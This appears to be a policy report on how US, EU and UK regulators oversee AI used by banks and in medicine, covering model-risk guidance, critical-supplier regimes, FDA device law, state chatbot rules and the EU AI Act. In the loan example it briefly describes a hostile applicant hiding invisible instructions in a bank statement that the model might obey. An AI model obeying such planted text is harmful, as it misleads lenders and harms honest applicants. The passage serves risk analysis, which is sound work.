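### The bureau and the banks in late 2026

The American bureau still has most of its legal powers but now uses them much less. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on December 1, 2026 that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases after changing its priorities. It has brought one new enforcement case since that change, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Almost 40 percent of the staff left between January 2025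 and July 2026. The bureau told the auditors that the changes were meant to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority.

The CFPB's leaders had wanted to go further, and in 2026 they proposed cutting the workforce by 67 percent. A judge approved an agreement with the staff union that put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a director, according to *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026). In September, a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to back Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One, for director. The administration says it will let Johnson decide whether to pursue the cuts, according to *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (Reuters, 2026).

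Another judge ruled that month that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. Two others had reached similar conclusions, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general won the case, which they had brought to keep the federal regulator operating (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026).

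Republicans accused the bureau of exceeding its authority under its previous director, Rohit Chopra. An inspector general's report in November found that the bureau had followed its procedures, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026).

The bureau now says it will give low priority to companies over which states have and use "ample authority", which could reasonably avoid duplicate inspections. But GAO found that the bureau had not defined the phrase or identified the companies, so a state can't tell which lenders have lost their federal examiner. The bureau has also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and joint enforcement with states. The FDA made a similar mistake with the New England Compounding Center when it deferred to Massachusetts without checking what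 the state did.

The OCC is again trying to exempt national banks from state law. The dispute is over escrow accounts, in which a lender holds the money a borrower pays in advance for property tax and insurance. Some states make lenders pay interest on that money. In 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide whether such a law interferes too much with national banks by comparing it with the laws in earlier cases. In its *Preemption Determination*, the OCC acknowledges that appeals courts have since disagreed, contrasting a May 2026 ruling with two from 2025. The OCC has now issued rules that displace these state laws. Ten states are asking a federal court to block the rules, Finkelstein (2026) reports in *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*.

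*OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) quotes critics who think the OCC is reviving the approach Congress curtailed after the crisis. But interest on escrow is worth far less to most families than protection from a ruinous loan, and federal law still requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay. State attorneys general can enforce the bureau's rules against national banks in court even if the bureau won't. They can't send examiners into those banks, though, so they may have to wait for borrowers to complain.

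## Banks that rely on outside models and suppliers

An examiner can ask a bank for almost any record it holds. This helps much less when the bank rents an AI model, because the developer keeps many of the most useful records and usually answers to no bank supervisor. American regulators have mostly responded by holding the bank responsible for whatever it buys. The EU and Britain do the same, and have also begun to supervise some suppliers directly.

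### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It used "model" to mean a quantitative method for producing estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. Many of these models involved no AI.

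SR 11-7 asked banks to validate their models by checking whether each model's design made sense, comparing its predictions with what later happened and monitoring it in use. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had no stake in it and had enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in a profitable model, for example, may lack the standing to get it fixed.

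A bank could not pass these duties to a supplier. If it bought a model, regulators expected it to obtain evidence of how the supplier had designed and tested the model, check that the model worked for the bank's purposes, and plan for the supplier ending support.

The two agencies and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, effective challenge and the bank's responsibility for models it buys. But the agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

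That promise probably weakens banks' bargaining position. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank could credibly tell a reluctant supplier that the bank's examiner would want to see the test results.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI. A footnote calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools therefore remain subject to the ordinary expectations for running a bank safely. The agencies plan to request public comment on the subject. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many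 of the problems themselves in the meantime. The trade group Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had considered even the 2011 guidance an effective foundation for managing AI, though it wanted clarifications.

The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's new term. The framework creates no requirements for banks, and it suggests that examiners focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

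### A loan application

Suppose a national bank uses a general-purpose model to help decide on personal loans. The model summarises each applicant's bank statements and written explanations, then recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer makes the decision. The bank accesses the model over the internet and has never had a copy of it.

The table combines points from the OCC's framework, as described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), with a duty from federal lending law. It also includes the evidence banks should seek under the April guidance about older types of purchased models.

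| What an examiner might ask to see | Who has it |
|---|---|
| A written purpose, with limits on what the model may read and do | The bank |
| An assessment of the harm a wrong recommendation could cause | The bank |
| Test results on past applications, and later defaults | The bank |
| Evidence that loan officers can and do overrule the model | The bank |
| Specific reasons for refusals, which applicants have a legal right to know | The bank, if it can establish what the reasons were |
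| A way to keep lending if the model fails | The bank |
| What data the developer used in training | The developer |
| A record of every change to the model | The developer |
| The developer's internal tests, including failures | The developer |

Missing information about training data can make the bank's own tests unreliable. Validators would normally give the model old applications and compare its recommendations with how the loans turned out. But a general-purpose model may have learned from text written after the bank made those loans. Given a waiter's application from late 2019, it may recommend refusal partly because its training data described the pandemic that closed restaurants a few months later. The test would then overstate how well the model will predict defaults among new applicants. If the developer discloses when the training data ends, the bank could limit the test to loans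 made after that date, but few of those borrowers would have had time to default.

Updates create another problem because the model the bank tested in March may not be the one it uses in June. The bank can keep a few hundred old applications and run them through the service every week. If the recommendations change, the bank will know that something is different, but not what, and a change that affects only unusual applicants may not show up. A contract can require the developer to give notice of updates or to keep one version available for a while. When the developer retires that version, the bank has to validate the next one.

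The developer's internal tests might show, for example, that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document. A dishonest applicant could exploit that by adding a line of invisible text to a bank statement. The bank might find the weakness itself, but only if someone there thought to test for it.

Effective challenge is also much weaker here. The bank's experts can rewrite the model's instructions, add checks or recommend dropping it, but they can't get its parameters changed unless the developer agrees. A very large bank may offer enough business to persuade the developer, but a small credit union almost certainly doesn't, and its regulator can't make up for this. According to State of AI, GAO identified the credit union regulator in May 2025 as a particular weak point because it has no legal power to examine outside suppliers. That regulator's guidance on model risk covered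 only models of interest-rate risk.

### American examiners can follow the work

Since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank pays another company to perform certain services, federal regulators have been able to examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The act lists tasks such as sorting cheques and posting interest, along with other clerical, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". Analysing loan applications plausibly fits that description. But Congress was thinking of a company that processed a bank's paperwork, and most of what an AI developer does has nothing to do with any particular bank.

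The act has no process for designating suppliers. Regulators decide which ones are important enough to examine regularly, and share their findings with the banks that use them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the Federal Reserve had examined an Amazon data centre in Virginia. But regulators don't publish a list of the companies they examine, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes an AI developer.

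### The EU's 19 critical suppliers

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets jointly and publicly designate certain technology suppliers as critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's financial customers are, how heavily those customers depend on it, and how easily they could replace it, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains.

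Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities used these to make their choices. The registers let the authorities see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank can see.

On November 18, 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. It includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It also omits Cloudflare, an internet company whose outage that same day disrupted websites around the world.

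One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate. If it finds a weakness, it can only recommend a remedy. The supplier may refuse if it explains why, and the authority can then publicise the refusal. As a last resort, supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service, but this power is hard to use because a supplier is critical precisely when banks can't easily leave it. DORA therefore puts pressure on the supplier through its customers, whereas the FDA reaches doctors through a drug's maker.

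Many of the suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the EU could have limited control over cloud companies even where the list names a European subsidiary. Morgan Lewis sees a risk that suppliers will cite official oversight as a reason for customers to accept less control of their own.

At a meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026, European officials indicated that they expected specialist AI developers to come under direct DORA oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026).

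### Britain's nine

In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers as "critical third parties", usually on the regulators' recommendation. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the legal test, which is whether a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. It expects a decision to take about six months.

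The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the designated suppliers. They can gather information, investigate, and restrict the services a supplier offers to financial firms. Unlike the EU authorities, they can also make binding rules for the suppliers themselves.

The UK Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical third parties from July 13, 2026. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). By early December the Treasury had not designated any specialist AI developer.

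Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train AI models, but the authorities designated only their cloud subsidiaries, and British oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector. If a bank rents a Google model through Google's cloud, supervisors may have some access to the service that delivers it, but that doesn't give them authority over how Google trains the model.

### One model, many banks

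A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found outside AI in 53 percent of high-materiality systems, those used for important work, at British financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The European Central Bank warned in November that reliance on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system. Its researchers found that firms could share a risk even if they used AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

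An outage is the most obvious shared risk. In October 2025, a failure in Amazon's cloud affected many financial firms at once. Banks can prepare for an outage by arranging a second supplier that doesn't depend on the same model or data centre.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice, because the service seems to be working. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If all five use the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, that rises to one in ten. Real lenders would fall in between, because they already share credit scores but add their own data and instructions to the model. Each bank could validate the model properly and find a tolerable error rate, yet have no way of knowing that the other lenders would refuse the same applicants. Fraud detection has a similar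 weakness, because a trick that fools the model at one bank will probably work at the others.

This is a strong argument for a regulator that can observe many banks at once. That regulator could limit how many banks rely on one model for the same decision, so it wouldn't necessarily have to supervise the model's developer. But the limit would be awkward to apply if one model was clearly better than the rest.

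### Can a financial regulator oversee a general-purpose model?

The existing regimes were designed mainly to keep services running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight is limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. A resilience supervisor would have little reason to object to a model that was always available but wrongly refused people, though the bank would still have to answer for those refusals.

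Bank supervisors know a great deal about loans but fairly little about training large AI models, and people who can test such models are expensive to hire. Charging suppliers fees could help cover that expense. EU suppliers already pay for their oversight, and British regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). But if the regulators of hospitals, cars and schools all built their own testing teams, a developer might face a dozen inspections of one model, each concerned with a small part of its use.

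Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic about supervising the banks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. His argument is convincing for the parts of the loan example that the bank controls, but less so for the developer's records, which an examiner can't get from a bank that has never seen them.

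Some of those records take much less expertise to review than others. A financial regulator doesn't need to understand how a model works to require notice before it changes or to ask how long the old version will remain available. British rules for critical suppliers already cover how those suppliers manage changes to their services. Judging the training data and internal tests takes specialists, and a financial regulator would do better to get their findings from a regulator of models, if there is one, than to try to reproduce them.

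## AI in medicine: devices, doctors and general-purpose chatbots

In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before they are sold. This is close to approving an AI model before it is used, which bank supervisors can't do. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. But its power depends on whether a product counts as a medical device, and much of the AI that doctors and patients use either doesn't count or has never been reviewed.

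### When software becomes a device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer a company's intent from its advertising and the product's design, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily prevent a product from counting as a device. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that a blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised device, although Whoop considered it a wellness product.

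In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe the test, which has four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
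- It works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The hospital chatbot that recommended daily methotrexate might well qualify for the exemption if it showed the nurse the protocol behind its answer. She could then have noticed that the protocol was for cancer patients. The exemption relies on her checking, but Reed and colleagues warned that people in her position may come to simply approve what the machine suggests.

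The FDA at first read the exemption narrowly. Its 2022 guidance said that software should generally offer a clinician several options, and that software giving one specific answer was probably a device. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, objected that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, mainly where only one option makes clinical sense. One example is a weekly dose of methotrexate for arthritis.

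Commissioner Martin Makary presented the revision as a way to promote AI, though the guidance never mentions AI specifically. The agency also skipped public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes this large. Software that benefits from eased enforcement is still legally a device, so a later commissioner could change the policy without going to Congress.

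### What the FDA checks and what it leaves to others

The maker of an AI device usually has to show the FDA that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It may do this by testing the software on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, often without a trial on new patients. Devices that pose the highest risks need stronger clinical evidence. The FDA also reviews the instructions for use. Since 2022 it has had explicit legal power to approve a maker's plan for future changes, so the maker doesn't have to file a new application for each planned update.

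The hospital decides whether to buy the product, which patients to use it on and how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Federal law doesn't generally require the hospital to test the product on its own patients first. A medical board can discipline a doctor who carelessly follows a bad recommendation, but it has no power over the software. The FDA generally can't stop a doctor from using an authorised device in an unauthorised way, just as it can't stop off-label prescribing.

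This is more complicated when a company builds a medical product on someone else's general-purpose model. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes and can't easily find the weaknesses the software inherits from the model. If the product is a medical device, the FDA can ask the software company about the model, but the company may know as little about the model as the bank did in the loan example.

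### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, added a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The tool is a fairly simple statistical model, much older in design than a chatbot. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a large test.

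*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated Epic's tool on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The accuracy of such a tool is usually measured as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

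At an alarm setting within Epic's recommended range, the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It still raised an alarm in 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The tool found 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but staff would have had to deal with nearly 7,000 alarms to find them.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to identify cases, which he thought too imprecise to be clinically useful. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the tool did little better than chance when they counted only its predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood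 culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so an alarm after that point isn't much help.

Epic could sell the tool without FDA review because the scope of the 2016 exemption was uncertain. The tool gave information to clinicians and didn't read images, so it looked like decision support. It was doubtful that clinicians could check the basis for its scores, since the model was proprietary, but the FDA didn't publish a final interpretation of the exemption until 2022. Hospitals could have tested the tool themselves, as Michigan's researchers did, but each had reason to assume that such a widely used product already worked.

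The 2022 guidance named software that alerts staff to sepsis as an example of a device. Under the 2026 revision, use in urgent situations can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Epic overhauled its sepsis tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In April 2024 the FDA authorised an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, so such a product can pass review.

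Even if every sepsis tool had federal authorisation, its performance would still vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study, which found that Epic's tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A single federal test can't show how the tool will perform in each hospital. From 2025, a separate federal rule required medical records companies to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested predictive tools like this one, which would make local checks easier. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

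### A chatbot with a disclaimer

Now suppose a woman with arthritis is at home and asks a general-purpose chatbot how often to take her methotrexate, and it tells her to take it every day. No nurse, hospital or medical software company is involved. The developer states in its terms that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice.

The 2016 exemption can't help the developer, because it covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that software that gives patients medical recommendations can still be a device. But the developer can argue that it never offered a medical product. A medical board would have no licensed person to discipline. State prosecutors might accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence or of deceiving consumers, and the woman could sue. But those remedies come after the harm, and courts have had few chances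 to apply them to chatbots.

Medical disclaimers have become harder to accept as stated. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about their test results. The company said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment, but also that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

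The FDA has discussed such products more than it has regulated them. Its digital health advisers met in November 2024 to consider devices that use generative AI, and again a year later to consider their use in mental health. The second meeting examined a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression, a clearly medical use. By July 2026 the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and had indicated that it would take a hands-off approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

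Testing a chatbot's medical knowledge does not establish that it helps patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. The chatbot users often left out important details or didn't pick up the right suggestion. A regulator that tested only the models would have missed this problem, although the models dated from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions.

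### Illinois bans the AI therapist

Illinois regulates the use of AI in therapy through its control over the profession. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, nobody may offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for transcribing sessions, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists, enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

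The law doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a medical device, so Illinois didn't have to wait for the FDA. It led the maker of Ash, a chatbot designed for therapy, to stop offering it in the state. But the law exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot can probably still talk to someone in Illinois about their depression every night if its developer doesn't call this therapy.

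That may be the wrong way round. A company that builds a chatbot for therapy has more reason to plan for a suicidal user than one that builds a chatbot to write emails and code. Some evidence also suggests that specialised chatbots can help. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth found that four weeks with their chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. However, staff monitored the conversations, and the trial didn't compare Therabot with another treatment. Illinois doesn't require anyone to measure whether its ban protects people or merely moves them to other chatbots.

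### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah took nearly the opposite approach. In January 2026 it began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A patient answers questions online and pays $4. The system can't start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances, and it must pass difficult cases to a doctor.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the contract, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription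 Renewals* (2026).

| | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| State body in charge | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with the Division of Professional Licensing |
| Whom the measure binds | Anyone who offers therapy in the state | One company, by contract |
| Role left for professionals | They must conduct the therapy | They review renewals, at first all of them and later a sample |
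| Evidence the measure produces | None required | Monthly reports from the company |

The doctors on Utah's medical board had no say in the trial and, according to the board's chairman, learned of it from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that the board's role is advisory and that, in the first phase, a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The two sides have since formed a working group.

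The results so far are encouraging but limited. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure to 97 percent. But the second review could only raise the figure, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had accepted. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of all cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about a third of them.

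The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask about a recent blood test, the doctor might not know about it either, and the two could agree on a dangerous renewal. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that no public information shows that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some drugs on the list require blood tests to be used safely.

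Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures that journalists obtained. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. The earlier 72 percent probably has a different base, perhaps one that excludes requests patients abandoned. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state.

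The plan for reducing human review is less clear than it should be. The state told the board in a letter that in the second phase a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would check 10 percent of cases in that phase. If the company is right, nine out of ten patients would get their drugs without a doctor reviewing the decision, much earlier than the board had reason to expect.

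Utah has approved more trials. In one, Nolla Health's AI will write initial prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who points out that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If Nolla's software is a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission even with Utah's approval. The same goes for Doctronic. Its executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell reporters whether they had approached the FDA.

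### Who gets to choose the regulator?

Epic's alarm, Doctronic's renewals and a general-purpose chatbot can all affect a patient's treatment. Yet Epic's alarm passed as support for professionals, Doctronic claims its renewals are medical practice, and the chatbot supposedly just provides information. Each description came from the company and led away from FDA review. Critics of disclaimers have a strong case here, since a developer can profit from medical use while using its terms of service to avoid the regulator that would normally oversee it.

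There are also serious arguments against simply extending device law. FDA review works best for a product with a defined purpose and fairly stable behaviour. A developer that had to prove each new model safe for every medical question might make its chatbot refuse to discuss health. That would hurt people who can't easily see a doctor, many of whom would use a search engine instead or ask nobody. Delay can harm patients in Utah too. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines, and about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. These figures come from a company that hopes to be paid to solve the problem, but running out of a blood-pressure drug is certainly dangerous.

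Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania proposes that AI systems meet common standards before they practise, much as doctors must pass examinations and train before they get a licence. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Licensing would at least let a board suspend an AI system's licence. But medical boards' expertise is in judging doctors, and the Utah board's experience suggests that they may not hear about an AI system until it is treating patients.

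The FDA could do more without new legislation, because it can already look past a disclaimer when judging a product's intended use. It could leave general health answers alone and concentrate on features built for medical decisions, such as those that read a patient's records and recommend a treatment or dose. Some features would be hard to classify, and some developers would remove useful ones to avoid regulation. But a company that invites the woman with arthritis to upload her prescriptions would struggle to argue that it didn't expect her to ask how to take them.

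## The EU AI Act: a central office for models, national authorities for systems

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU answers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't avoid the AI Office, its main regulator, by saying that the chatbot doesn't offer medical advice. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the systems that other firms build on those models, and the organisations that use them. The Act divides model regulation from use regulation more thoroughly than any other law, but its strictest rules for systems don't apply until December 2027.

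### Three sets of duties

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties in some cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the category is broader than frontier models, because a model can be general-purpose without being among the most capable.

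Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to be one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The firm that sells an AI system under its own name is its "provider". The provider's duties are heavy only if the system is "high-risk", which depends mostly on its intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, education and credit scoring. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, examine its data for bias, write instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must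 follow the instructions, put competent people in charge and watch for problems.

| Who has the duties | Main articles | Usual enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | 53 | AI Office | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | 53 and 55 | AI Office | Same |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 8–22, 43, 72 and 73 | National authority | December 2, 2027 for Annex III; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
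| Deployer of a high-risk system | 26, and for some 27 | National authority | Same |

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its model, and restrict or recall the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National authorities can inspect a provider's records and premises, and order it to correct or withdraw a system.

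Developers of the riskiest models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission hasn't yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

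### What a developer must tell the firms that use its model

Firms that build on a model need to know enough about it to meet their own duties. Article 53 therefore requires the developer to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to them. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the model can perform, its architecture, its licence and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include internal test results, which the developer of a model with systemic risk must document for the AI Office but needn't show to a firm building a recruitment tool.

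Article 25(4) can fill some of this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small firm probably can't negotiate much from a large developer, but since 2026 the law has listed a breach of this rule as punishable by a fine.

A firm that thinks a developer has broken the rules can also complain to the AI Office, but it may hesitate if its whole product depends on that developer.

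Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that documents can be enough. A developer can't foresee every risk that appears once another firm connects the model to particular tools and data, such as the methotrexate error. The required disclosures are also too general to help that firm oversee the resulting system.

### When a firm takes on someone else's duties

For systems, Article 25 makes a firm the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. As an example of the last, AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* describes connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants. An employer that did this would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it.

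Under the 2026 amendments, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, the summariser's original provider must then help by supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant a good reason to write terms of service that forbid customers from using it for hiring, though some do so anyway.

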